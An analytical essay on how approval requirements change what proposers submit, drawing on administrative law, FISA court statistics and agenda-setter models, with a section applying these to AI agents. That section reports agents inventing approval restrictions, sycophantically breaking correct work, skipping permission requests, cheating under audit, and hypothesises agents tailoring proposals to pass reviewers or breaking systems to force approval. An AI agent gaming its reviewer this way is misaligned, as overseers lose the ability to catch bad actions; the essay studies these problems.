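# How an approval requirement changes what a proposing agent chooses to propose

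## How an approval requirement acts before anyone reviews a proposal

An approval requirement is a rule that bars someone from taking an action until someone else approves it. For example, a police force needs a judge's warrant before it taps a telephone, and a junior official needs a superior's signature before committing public money. The proposer is the person, organization or AI agent that selects the action and submits it, and the reviewer is the person or body that must approve it.

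An approval requirement has an obvious effect when reviewers refuse a proposal, but it can also have an effect before they see one. A proposer who knows they will have to explain an action, and perhaps defend it, may drop it, alter it or pick a different one.

A manager in a city parks department can spend up to $10,000 on his own authority but needs the director's signature for anything larger. He wants to replace the irrigation system in one of the parks, which would cost more than that. If he submits a request and the director turns it down, that is selection by the reviewer, and the refused form stays on file. But he first has to fill in the form, justify the request and sign it, and he may give up partway through. That is selection by the proposer, and it usually leaves no record because he never submitted the request.

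### Five ways the proposer's choice can change

The manager may try to write the justification and find that he has no good reason for the proposal. American judges describe this problem as "it won't write", a phrase that *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (Oldfather, 2008) traces through several judges' writings. Judge Alvin Rubin described reading the briefs, deciding to affirm or reverse, and then failing to draft an acceptable opinion for that result. Judge Richard Posner observed that reasoning can seem sound in the head but half-baked on paper, partly because the writer starts to wonder how an audience would react. Justification discipline is the filtering that comes from having to explain and defend a proposal. It can work even when the director never reads the form, as long as the manager fills it in honestly.

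Usually this improves what he proposes, since an action nobody can give a reason for is more often a bad one. But Oldfather also reviews psychological research on "verbal overshadowing", in which putting the grounds for a decision into words makes the decision worse. He expects the problem mainly in complex, fact-heavy cases that depend on judgments people find hard to articulate, and he warns that the experiments were done in settings very different from a courtroom. A manager who can tell from long experience that a contractor will let him down, but can't say how he knows, might end up hiring that contractor because he had to write down his reasons.

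With anticipated rejection, a manager may have good reasons for a proposal but withholds or changes it because he expects the director to refuse it. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called the general idea the rule of anticipated reactions and discussed it in part of a chapter in *Man and His Government*. Whether anticipating rejection improves proposals depends on the reviewer's standards and on how well the proposer knows them. Managers will send fewer wasteful proposals to a director who reliably turns them down, but they will stop sending new ideas, including good ones, to a director who turns down anything unfamiliar.

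Preparing a proposal and its justification takes the manager time and effort, whatever the director decides. He will submit only if the chance of approval, multiplied by what the project is worth to him, exceeds this submission cost. The cost therefore screens out projects that matter little to him, but does little to deter bad projects that he wants very much. Some of the projects it screens out are bad, but others are small, sensible repairs. The loss of sound proposals that the requirement discourages is called chilling.

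The manager tailors a proposal when he chooses or presents it to suit what he thinks the director favours, whatever its merit. If she likes climate projects, he describes the irrigation system as a climate project. If she likes ribbon-cuttings, he proposes a playground instead of work on the drains. Tailoring improves proposals only by luck, and it can make a weak one harder for her to recognize.

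Finally, he can act without submitting a proposal, for example by splitting an $18,000 contract into two of $9,000 or booking the work as an emergency repair. Both sound and bad projects then go ahead without review, and if he mainly hides the ones he expects to be rejected, bad projects are over-represented among those that skip review.

One way to tell these effects apart is to imagine that everyone knows the director signs every proposal she receives. Anticipated rejection and tailoring should then disappear, because proposers no longer need to please her to get approval. The burden of submitting a proposal remains the same. The discipline of justifying it may also remain, if that discipline comes from writing the justification rather than from expecting someone to read it. An approval requirement can therefore change behaviour, for better or worse, even when the reviewer approves everything.

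### Why a high approval rate shows so little

The approval rate is the share of submitted proposals that the reviewer accepts. A small worked example shows how this rate can be high even when the reviewer is really reviewing, although critics of a review process often cite a high rate as proof that nobody is.

Suppose a proposer has 100 candidate actions, of which 70 are sound and 30 are bad. The reviewer accepts every sound action and rejects half of the bad ones. If the proposer submits all 100, the reviewer approves 85, including 15 bad ones. If the proposer withholds 24 of the bad ones, the reviewer receives 76, rejects 3 and approves 73. The approval rate rises from 85% to 96%, and only 3 bad actions go ahead. If the proposer submits all 100 to a reviewer who accepts everything, the approval rate is 100% and all 30 bad actions go ahead. The table shows more cases with the same 100 candidates.

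| Proposer | Reviewer | Submitted | Approved | Approval rate | Bad actions that go ahead | Sound actions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submits everything | Rejects half of the bad ones | 100 | 85 | 85% | 15 | 0 |
| Withholds 24 bad | Rejects half of the bad ones | 76 | 73 | 96% | 3 | 0 |
| Withholds 26 bad and 23 sound | Rejects half of the bad ones | 51 | 49 | 96% | 2 | 23 |
| Submits everything | Accepts everything | 100 | 100 | 100% | 30 | 0 |
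| Withholds exactly the 15 bad ones that the reviewer would reject | Rejects half of the bad ones | 85 | 85 | 100% | 15 | 0 |
| Withholds all 30 bad | Would reject any bad one | 70 | 70 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

An approval rate of 100% is compatible with 30 bad actions, 15 or none. A rate of 96% is compatible with a requirement that deters no sound proposals and with one that deters a third of them. The number of refusals is no more informative. If the proposer withholds 24 bad actions and the reviewer refuses 3, the requirement stops 27, but only the 3 refusals are recorded. All of this assumes that withheld actions don't happen. If the proposer takes those 24 actions without submitting them, 27 bad actions go ahead in all, and the approval rate is still 96%.

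The best-known real dispute of this kind concerns the U.S. Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears government requests for surveillance in secret, normally with only the government present. Between 1979 and 2012 federal agencies submitted 33,900 requests and the judges denied eleven, an approval rate of 99.97%. Many critics called the court a rubber stamp. Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, replied that the requests are not a random sample of the surveillance the government would like to conduct. An application takes time and resources and puts the government's reputation at stake, and after tens of thousands of applications its lawyers know what the court will refuse. The judges also tend to indicate how they will rule before the lawyers finalize a request, so the lawyers can strengthen a doubtful request or drop it. Clarke emphasizes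 these early indications because without them one would expect the lawyers to submit requests with, say, an 80% chance of approval, and the approval rate would be lower.

Ordinary criminal wiretap requests fit the same pattern, with courts approving 99.93% of 50,419 between 1968 and 2012. But this is weak support, because careful selection by proposers would produce such a rate and so, as Clarke concedes, would judges everywhere approving requests without real scrutiny. The approval rate alone can't show which explanation is right.

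Counting applications from the draft stage is more informative than counting only final ones. Walton (2013), then presiding judge of the U.S. Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the usual approval figure covers only final applications, and that the government changes or withholds many others first, often after a judge has signalled disapproval. Over three months, 24.4% of matters changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions, though he added that what counts as substantive is partly a judgment call. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reports both counts for 2025. Of 254 final applications, 250 sought electronic surveillance, and the court approved all 250. Of 257 proposed applications, counted at the draft stage, the court granted 157 (about 61%) as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied 3 in full. The two counts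 cover nearly the same requests, but neither includes those that agency lawyers rejected before anything reached the court.

High approval rates can of course also come from reviewers who aren't looking. Claude Code, a coding agent, asks its user's permission before it runs a command, and according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts, while they reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits. The company takes the 97% as a sign of reflexive clicking. On its own the figure can't bear that reading, because most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. A separate test can. In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters swapped one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.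 Planting the bad proposal takes the proposer's own selection out of the picture, which is what a measure of the reviewer needs. (The testers were not working on their own code, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated replacement, so the exact figure may flatter the replacement.)

### What an AI agent may lack

The same five effects may not all occur when the proposer is an AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. Several of them seem to depend on facts about people.

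The effort of submitting a proposal is the clearest case. A language model can write in seconds a justification that would take the parks manager an afternoon, so it has little reason to hold back a marginal proposal. The approval requirement should therefore deter fewer good proposals, but it should also filter out fewer weak ones before review, leaving more for the reviewer to catch.

Anticipated rejection can shape a proposal only if the proposer can predict the reviewer and loses something by being wrong. People lose face and time, but an agent may lose almost nothing and may even gain, because a refusal gives it information. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tested agents that had to draw up plans using facts held by a person. One model, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked only 0.6 questions per episode. Its loss (lower is better) started at 0.98 and fell to 0.62 after up to two rounds of rejection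 and revision. For a proposer in that position, submitting a poor plan and reading the refusal is a low-effort substitute for thinking ahead.

Having to justify a proposal seems to discipline a writer only if he can discover that his own case is weak, and would then rather drop the proposal than make it look stronger than it is. Whether a language model's written reasons constrain its choice is an open empirical question. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that an explicit step for discarding unjustified tool calls reduced unneeded calls more than writing justifications alone.

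Tailoring, by contrast, needs little more than a sense of what the reviewer likes, which language models have. The AI counterpart is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that break correct work after a user mistakenly complains about it.

An AI agent may act without submitting a proposal because it doesn't notice that approval is called for, whereas the parks manager who splits a contract knows the rule. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models the same scenarios in two forms, once as a proposed action to judge and once as a task to carry out with tools. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when it carried out the task; the largest drop was from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two forms differed in several ways, and the task version never mentioned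 permission, so this isn't evidence that agents dodge a rule they know about. When a written policy determined the right answer, the three models tested chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time.

The hardest case is an agent that foresees the consequences of an action better than its reviewer does. Suppose the agent in the 100-candidate example knows exactly which 15 bad actions the reviewer would reject. If expected refusal is all that restrains it, it withholds those 15 and submits the other 15 bad ones, which are approved and carried out. The harm is the same as if it had submitted everything, but the approval rate rises from 85% to 100%. In the earlier case, withholding reduced the number of bad actions carried out to 3 only because the proposer also dropped 12 that the reviewer would have passed. A human proposer may do that because he can't tell which of his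 weak proposals the director will catch. An agent that predicts its reviewer well has less of this doubt, so it needs another reason to drop a bad action that it could get approved.

Such an agent also has more room to tailor its proposals, since the reviewer may depend on it to explain what will happen. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), reviewers approved fewer unsafe actions by agents when the relevant evidence was visible, and fewer still with a summary of the consequences, though the second reduction was uncertain. The paper warns that a confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers, but it did not test this. The approval requirement also prevents sound proposals when the agent sees a benefit that the reviewer can't follow and therefore expects rejection.

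### What each kind of evidence can show

Withheld proposals rarely leave a record, so methods for studying them differ mostly in how researchers reconstruct what the proposer would have done without the approval requirement. Legal scholarship offers careful accounts of how having to give reasons might discipline an official, along with judges' testimony that an opinion sometimes "won't write." This testimony shows that judges have the experience but not how often, and they may remember the opinions that failed better than the many that were easy to write. Researchers can use formal models to derive which way proposals should shift under stated assumptions about costs and beliefs, but not to establish whether real proposers meet those assumptions.

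Laboratory experiments on accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify a judgment to others, have a comparison group and can therefore isolate the effect of that expectation, but their tasks are artificial and the stakes are low. Randomized trials in clinics also have a comparison group and count decisions about real patients, but they cover a narrow range of decisions. When an institution adds or removes an approval rule, researchers can compare total activity before and after, including actions that nobody would have submitted for approval. But other things tend to change at the same time, and researchers can't tell from a fall in activity alone whether the missing actions were sound or bad.

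With AI agents, an experimenter can rerun the same situation many times and change one sentence, which isolates the wording of a rule more cleanly than any study of human officials could. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied notes that agents write to themselves in the middle of a long task. Some of these notes contained restrictions that didn't exist, such as a need for approval to publish on an internal wiki. Replacing the instruction "Some actions need approval." with a sentence on where such requirements come from cut the share of notes with invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% on fresh tasks, while requests for necessary approvals barely changed. But the models were small and the tasks synthetic, and a result this sensitive to one sentence may not hold in other settings.

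The measured effect of oversight also depends on which outcome an experimenter counts. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), telling agents that a human auditor reviewed their shared chat doubled the number of posts about their own tasks. Most of those posts flagged a test that contradicted the instructions, and several addressed "the team lead", as if the agents saw the auditor as an audience rather than a threat. Cheating fell only slightly, and the researchers treat that comparison as exploratory.

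## Legal arguments for making officials give reasons

Lawyers have long argued that officials decide better when they have to state their reasons, even if no court ever reads them. A federal appeals court made this argument briefly in *Citizens Association of Georgetown v. Zoning Commission* (1973). Washington's Zoning Commission had declined to put a temporary limit on building along the Georgetown waterfront, in an order that gave no reasons. The court gave the commission 45 days to supply some, mainly because the judges wanted to know what they were reviewing. But they added that when an agency states its reasons, "for itself and for the public", it is less likely to act arbitrarily or carelessly and more likely to be consistent. They cited no study for this, and most legal writing on the subject also treats it as common sense.

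An agency that expects a lawsuit needs a justification ready before it acts, much like the parks manager who expects the director to read his form. Judicial review is not strictly an approval requirement, though, because a court usually reviews an agency's decision after the agency has made it, and only if someone sues.

### Who the reasons are for

*Reasoned Administration* (Mashaw, 2007) compares the duty to give reasons in American and European Union law. Officials have selfish motives to explain themselves to superiors, legislators and courts, who can punish them, and to other agencies, whose cooperation they need. They have much less motive to explain themselves to the members of the public over whom they hold power, which may be why the law gives those people a right to reasons.

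In American law, the right to be given reasons mostly depends on something else, such as a hearing or a lawsuit. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare benefits, the Supreme Court said officials should state their reasons to show that they had relied on the rules and the evidence from the hearing. For general regulations, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires only a "concise general statement" of their basis and purpose. In 1968 an appeals court read those words as requiring enough detail to show which major policy issues came up and why the agency responded as it did. According to Mashaw, this lets people who comment on a draft regulation force the agency to consider problems it might have preferred to ignore.

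The text of the European treaties goes further, since it requires reasons for general measures that private parties often can't challenge in court. Mashaw takes this as a sign that reasons matter apart from any lawsuit. He argues that an authority that gives no reasons treats people as objects, and that citizens of a democracy therefore have a basic right to reasons. This argument doesn't depend on whether giving reasons changes decisions, so it can't be used as evidence that it does.

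Mashaw quotes Justice Thurgood Marshall, who wrote in a 1972 dissent that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist." If Marshall is right, the duty to give reasons is an unusually well-targeted burden on making a proposal, because it falls mostly on officials who have no good reason to offer. This is plausible for the decision Marshall had in mind, a university's refusal to rehire a teacher, which an administrator could explain in a paragraph. It is much less plausible for a safety regulation backed by thousands of pages of technical evidence.

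### What a reason commits its giver to

Frederick Schauer gave the best-known account of what people do when they give a reason, first in "Giving Reasons" (1995) and later in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). A reason is nearly always broader than the decision it supports. A doctor who says she prescribed a statin because the patient had high cholesterol has given a reason to prescribe it to other patients with high cholesterol. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, because other people reasonably rely on the reason, and the person who gave it is therefore committed, at least presumptively, to following it next time.

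An official who must give a reason may consider, before he acts, whether it fits his other decisions. Suppose a parks manager justifies a new irrigation system by saying it will pay for itself in ten years. The director can then ask why he opposed a cheaper system in another park that would have paid for itself in six. If he expects this question, he may look for a better reason, or realize that he doesn't believe the one he has.

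The commitment is weaker than a promise in practice, as one of Schauer's own examples shows. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce private agreements that barred Black buyers from owning homes. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes the state's action once a court enforces it. Applied consistently, that reasoning would cover any will or trespass claim with a racial motive, but the Court declined to follow it that far, and nobody could make it do so.

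Schauer also points out that giving a broad reason commits a court in future cases whose facts it can't foresee, so a careful court may give a narrow reason or none. An official can likewise write "given the particular circumstances of this site" and commit himself to almost nothing, in which case the duty to give reasons changes his wording but not his choice. Oldfather reports that Schauer's 1995 article recommends giving reasons where abstraction is useful but not where the particulars of a case matter most.

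### Why the reasons have to exist beforehand

A duty to give reasons would do little to constrain an agency's original choice if the agency could act first and have its lawyers find a justification after someone sued. American courts have several rules against justifying a decision this way.

The central legal argument comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), which held that courts must judge an agency's action by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let the managers of a utility holding company profit from shares they bought while the company was reorganizing. It said that court precedents on the duties of managers required this. The Supreme Court found that they did not, and it refused to uphold the order on other grounds that the Commission could have relied on but hadn't.

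*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) shows how court review can give officials an incentive to record their reasons. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a highway route without writing down why, then offered sworn statements in court. The Supreme Court called these "post hoc" rationalizations and sent the case back for an inquiry in which the Secretary might have to testify. But under *United States v. Morgan* (1941), courts normally don't question officials about their thinking if a written explanation from the time of the decision exists. Mashaw observes that an administrator who wants to stay out of court is therefore well advised to write down his reasons when he decides.

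In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court extended the duty to give reasons to options the agency had not chosen. A federal safety agency had repealed a rule requiring cars to have automatic seatbelts or airbags because it had come to doubt that the belts would do much good. It never discussed requiring airbags instead. The Court said that the agency had "submitted no reasons at all" on this point and found the repeal arbitrary. After such a ruling, a drafter has to consider the obvious alternatives while the agency can still choose one of them. This is probably the most direct way court review can improve a proposal before a court sees it.

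The Supreme Court strictly enforced the bar on later reasons in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The case concerned DACA, a program that let certain immigrants who had come to the country as children apply to stay and work. About 700,000 people used it. The department had created it by memorandum, without public comment (Wolfman 2021). In 2017 the acting secretary, Elaine Duke, ended the program because she said it was unlawful. After a district court found her explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a fuller memo. Notice & Comment's *What the DACA Rescission Case Means for Administrative Law* stresses that everyone agreed the department could end DACA, and that the dispute was about how. The Court held, five to four, that Duke's explanation was inadequate, and it refused to consider Nielsen's additional reasons. The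 government had argued that a court had invited Nielsen's memo and that the memo reflected the responsible secretary's views, but according to Notice & Comment, the majority treated it as a rationalization after the fact.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh replied in dissent that the bar exists to stop lawyers from inventing justifications in court, and that a memo from the head of the department is the department's own explanation. His argument is stronger if the aim is to find out whether a policy has a good justification, since the fuller memo is more informative. But accepting the memo would have shown the next secretary that she could act first and find reasons later, so the majority's argument is stronger if the aim is to make officials think before they act.

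Kochan (2015), in *Constituencies and Contemporaneousness in Reason-Giving*, distinguishes when an agency works out its reasons from when it discloses them, which these cases tend to treat as one question. He wants both to happen at the time of the decision, for the benefit of the public and regulated companies as well as the courts. When the reasons are worked out seems to matter more for what an official proposes, because he can still change his mind while working them out in private, whereas prompt publication mainly adds people whose reactions he has to anticipate.

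None of these rules stops an agency from reaching the same result again with a better explanation. The Commission did this after *Chenery*, and the Supreme Court upheld its second order in 1947. For a similar reason, Walters (2020), in *Why Proceduralism Won't Save Us from Trump*, doubted that the DACA ruling would restrain a determined administration. A repeated result doesn't prove that the duty is useless, since the first order may have been a sound decision poorly explained. But because agencies can repeat a result, a count of their losses in court overstates how many decisions the duty changes.

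### What "it won't write" can prove

The most direct testimony that having to give reasons disciplines decisions comes from judges who say that their planned reasoning sometimes fails when they try to write the opinion. Patricia Wald, a federal appeals judge, reported in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* (1995) that it is "not so unusual" for a judge to change the rationale, or even the result, partway through writing for this reason. She thought that writing tested a decision more than the judges' vote or the courtroom argument did, because the author knows that others will hold her responsible for the logic.

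Wald also described what happens when that responsibility is missing. In the year to September 1994, federal appeals courts issued 7,019 published opinions and 20,114 unpublished ones. Nobody could cite the unpublished ones as precedent, and law clerks drafted most of them, often within days. Wald thought that writing such opinions did not prompt self-doubt. If she is right, much of the discipline comes from expecting critical readers, so a form that nobody reads would help the parks manager less than one might hope. The comparison is rough, though, because the unpublished cases were supposed to be the easy ones, and clerks rather than judges usually wrote the opinions.

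Judges also chose which cases received a full published opinion. Wald had seen colleagues agree to leave an opinion unpublished to avoid a long argument about the law, and would-be dissenters accept a result they disliked as long as it set no precedent. When a committee of lawyers applied her court's own criteria to its unpublished decisions, it questioned 40% of the choices not to publish. Leaving an opinion unpublished for these reasons looks a lot like the manager splitting his contract in two.

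So the testimony is good evidence that writing sometimes changes a judge's mind. It is weaker evidence that writing changes who wins, because a judge may change the rationale but not the result, and Oldfather expects the rationale to change more often. The testimony also can't show that a new result was better, and Oldfather concedes that there may be no reliable way to tell beforehand whether writing will help in a given case.

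Schauer is more skeptical of the phrase. In his view, a judge who finds that a judgment "won't write" must have decided first and then looked for law to support the decision. On this reading, having to write reasons blocks only results that no respectable argument will support, and a good lawyer can find a respectable argument for either side of most close cases. Experiments that ask only some judges to write reasons are a better way to find out how much difference writing makes.

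### A reason made to order

The fight over the 2020 census shows how an official who wants a result can find a respectable argument for it. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to ask every household whether its members were citizens. He overruled the unanimous advice of the Census Bureau's experts, NWPB's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census* reports. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

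The Supreme Court compared this explanation with the department's records in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). According to Justia's summary of the case, Ross began taking steps to add the question a week into his tenure, with no concern for the Voting Rights Act, and his staff tried to get other agencies to ask for citizenship data before settling on the Act as the rationale. The Court concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and, by five votes to four, upheld the decision to send the matter back to the department.

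Judged by itself, the department's explanation would have passed review. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in its summary of the ruling (2019), describes it as reasonable and reasonably explained. Officials were able to write a convincing justification, so the test that Wald describes would not have revealed a problem. The department responded to the duty to give reasons by tailoring its explanation. Officials spent months looking for a reason that a court would accept, and kept the proposal.

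The duty to give reasons helped expose the contrived one, because Ross had to put a reason on record that the challengers could check against the emails and memos. They could do so only because the courts looked further behind an official explanation than they normally do. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of requiring them. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two colleagues, would have let the decision stand, Courthouse News reported. The majority accepted that agencies typically have unstated reasons as well as stated ones, but objected that the only stated reason here was not a real one. A future secretary could avoid that problem by including one genuine reason or by leaving less evidence in emails.

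Exposure mattered partly because the government had little time left. The ruling left the administration free to try again, as SCOTUSblog explained at the time, but the government had told the justices that it had to finalize the form by the end of that month. The census went ahead without the question. With another year, the department might have come back with the same proposal and a better record.

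A secretary who dropped a similar idea because he had no honest reason for it would, of course, have left no lawsuit to study.

### Whether the duty discourages regulation

The main objection to strict review of reasons is that it makes agencies regulate less or by other means, which legal scholars call ossification. Mashaw himself thinks that the courts' demand for "reasons and yet more reasons" may seriously impede regulation. He draws on his work with David Harfst about the car safety agency that lost the *State Farm* case. In their account, the agency retreated from writing safety standards, which the courts examined closely, and relied more on recalling defective cars, which required far less justification. In the terms of the parks manager example, this is both chilling and a switch to actions that avoid review.

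In "Testing the Ossification Thesis" (2012), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee statistically tested the objection that the burden of justification cripples rulemaking, using data on the volume and speed of federal rulemaking between 1950 and 1990. If the objection were right, agencies should have issued fewer rules and taken longer over each as procedures multiplied. The Yackees found only weak evidence of either effect. Agencies still issued many rules, mostly fairly quickly.

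This is a problem for the strongest versions of the ossification claim, but a weaker version could still be true. A count of rules includes routine updates and ambitious safety standards alike, and the time from proposal to final rule can be measured only for rules that officials proposed. If officials drop the hardest rules first, the remaining ones might even be finished faster. White House review also changed over the same years, which makes it hard to isolate the courts' effect.

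The Supreme Court's recent decisions differ on how closely judges should review agencies' reasoning. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Court applied demanding review in the style of *State Farm*. It blocked an air pollution plan while litigation continued because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to explain whether the plan still made sense if some of the states dropped out. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court told judges to defer much more to agencies about what an environmental impact statement has to cover. A lower court had thrown out the approval of a Utah railway because the statement, which ran to thousands of pages, did not adequately cover the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The justices reversed that decision without dissent.

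Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied on the ossification argument. He wrote that intrusive review had led agencies to produce ever longer statements for fear of being sued, and that fewer projects got started. He mostly asserted this rather than demonstrating it, and abandoned projects, like other withheld proposals, are hard to count. The ruling concerns environmental statements and leaves *Chenery* and *State Farm* in place. Agencies should spend less on defensive paperwork where the ruling applies. But if Wald is right that writers are careful because they expect critical readers, agencies may also think a little less carefully about what goes into their statements.

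## Formal models of a proposer who expects review

Carl Friedrich illustrated his rule of anticipated reactions with a story about Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. When asked how much public opinion affected foreign policy, Crowe could think of only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which it had forced the Foreign Office to change course. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked his colleagues' almost daily discussions of how Parliament and the public would react to a possible move. The officials rarely had to reverse a policy because they had already allowed for the reaction.

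Friedrich concluded that even one visible reversal suggests that the people who forced it also influence many other decisions. This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't show how large that influence is, and the reversal might be an isolated case. Formal models fill part of this gap, because a modeller can specify what the proposer wants and what the reviewer will accept, then work out how far the proposal moves.

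### A proposal at the edge of what the reviewer accepts

The standard model comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), which was written with local votes on public spending in mind. An official, the "agenda setter", proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level the law fixes in advance, such as last year's budget or zero. The setter wants the largest budget he can get and knows exactly what the voters will accept.

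Suppose proposals are points on a line, the status quo is 0, and a single reviewer prefers proposals closer to her ideal of 3. She will accept anything from 0 to 6, because 6 is no further from her ideal than 0 is. (At exactly 6 she is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes.) A proposer who wants 10 therefore proposes 6, and she approves it. Her veto moves the outcome from 10 to 6 even though she never uses it.

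The reviewer would have chosen 3, and 6 is exactly as good for her as the status quo. Her veto protects her from anything worse than the status quo, but it gets her nothing more because she can't make a counteroffer. If the proposer had wanted only 5, he would have proposed 5 with or without the approval requirement.

The result depends heavily on what happens after a refusal. If refusing would leave the reviewer at −2 instead of 0, she would accept anything up to 8. Romer and Rosenthal prove a general version for voters. As long as the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it never shrinks the approved budget and often enlarges it.

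Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters may be better off if the official can spend some money without asking them, though they admit this seems perverse. In the example on the line, suppose the proposer can spend 2 without approval. A refusal now leaves spending at 2, so the reviewer accepts only proposals between 2 and 4, and he proposes 4. This is closer to her ideal than the outcome when all spending needs approval. The argument supports giving a parks manager a small budget that needs no signature, but only if he would spend that money anyway and his larger requests are for more of the same thing. Romer and Rosenthal applied it to bills that would have made Congress review federal programs from a base of zero every five years. They warned that this could strengthen the agencies whose programs Congress could least bear to lose.

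Oregon's school districts offered a possible test of the model, because they needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal maximum that depended on their 1916 spending. If the model is right, districts that happened to spend little in 1916 should have larger budgets decades later, other things being equal, because their voters face a worse fallback if they reject a proposal. In 1978 Romer and Rosenthal were still developing this test.

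Their setter never loses a vote because he knows the voters' limit, but a proposer who is less certain of the limit sometimes will. Suppose his benefit equals the amount approved, and he thinks the reviewer's limit is equally likely to be 6 or 8. Proposing 8 is worth 4 to him on average, so he proposes 6, which is sure to pass. If he is 80% sure that the limit is 8, proposing 8 is worth 6.4 on average, so he proposes 8, and the reviewer refuses one time in five. The number of refusals therefore depends on how confident proposers are as well as how strict the reviewer is.

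If an AI agent predicted its reviewer's decisions better than a person could, its proposals would get closer to the limit of what she would accept and leave her with less of the benefit. The agent might also move that limit. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter can't affect the fallback, but an agent with software tools often can. If it takes a database apart and then asks for permission to rebuild it in a new format, refusing would leave her with a broken database. She then has more reason to approve, whether or not the agent intended this.

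### When a bad action is worth submitting

Romer and Rosenthal's setter loses nothing by making a proposal and loses only the project if voters reject it. The following rule adds a loss for making a proposal and a further loss if it is rejected. The rule is a simple illustration and doesn't come from a published model.

Let b be the proposer's benefit if the action goes ahead, q the probability that the reviewer rejects it, k the penalty for a rejection (lost reputation, for example) and c the submission cost. The proposer submits when

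(1 − q)b − qk > c

The left side is what he expects to gain from the reviewer's decision, and the right side is what he loses whatever she decides. The penalty is 5 throughout the table.

| Action | Benefit b | Rejection probability q | Expected gain | If submitting costs 4 | If submitting is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, and the reviewer catches half of such actions | 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Withholds | Submits |
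| Bad, and the reviewer catches one in twenty | 10 | 0.05 | 9.25 | Submits | Submits |
| Small but sound | 3 | 0.05 | 2.6 | Withholds | Submits |

The last column describes a language model that writes justifications with almost no effort. It submits the small, sound action that a busy person would not have bothered to propose, which is a gain. But it also submits the bad action that the reviewer has an even chance of catching. All of these bad actions now reach her and she approves half of them, whereas none reached her when a justification took 4 units of effort.

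The proposer submits whenever q, the probability of rejection, is below (b − c)/(b + k), where b is the action's value to him, c is the burden of submitting, and k is the penalty for a refusal. If b is 10 and k is 5, a rejection probability above 40% deters him when c is 4, but it takes more than 67% when c is 0. When submitting is no burden, the reviewer can make up for the lost deterrence only by rejecting more often or by increasing the penalty. If there is no penalty either, the proposer submits anything that has some chance of approval.

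The proposer may also try again after a rejection. If each review is an independent coin toss, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one approval. Reviewers who remember the earlier attempts would be much harder to get past, but an agent can reword its case each time and may not always face the same reviewer.

A proposer who loses nothing by submitting probably also tires the reviewer, since a justification that takes seconds to write can still take her ten minutes to check. If she reads less carefully to keep up, q falls, and still more bad actions become worth submitting. A rejection probability of 0.05 is plausible, since Anthropic's testers did about as badly late in their sessions.

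When the reviewer recognizes so few bad actions, the submission cost hardly matters. It would have to exceed 9.25 to deter the bad action in the second row, and almost nobody would then propose a small action. Penalties don't help much either. With no submission cost, the penalty would have to exceed 190 to deter the same bad action, and it would also deter a sound action worth 10 if the reviewer wrongly rejected one in twenty such actions.

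If the reviewer can't tell bad actions from sound ones at all, q is the same for both. A submission cost or penalty then filters proposals only by how much the proposer wants them, so it can't separate a bad action from a sound one he wants equally. This filtering is still useful to the reviewer if the actions he wants most also tend to be the better ones.

### Effort as a signal

Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, models the demanding review that courts give agencies' reasons in cases like *State Farm*. Critics of hard look review complain that generalist judges can't follow the technical material and that agencies spend enormous effort preparing it. Stephenson accepts both complaints for the sake of argument. If an impressive record takes great effort to prepare, an agency will prepare one only for a policy it values highly. A judge can therefore learn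 something about how much the agency values the policy from the effort it made, even if she understands none of the content.

In his example, OSHA, the U.S. workplace safety regulator, is considering a limit on a pollutant. OSHA knows how many lives the limit would save, while the court knows only that the number is between 0 and 20, with every number equally likely. OSHA considers the limit worthwhile if it saves more than 12 lives, but the court would want 18. If OSHA adopts the rule without explanation, the court can infer that it saves between 12 and 20 lives, or 16 on average, and strikes it down. If compiling a record takes effort that OSHA weighs as heavily as four lives, OSHA would compile one only for a rule that saves at least 16. A rule with a record therefore saves 18 lives on average, and the court upholds it.

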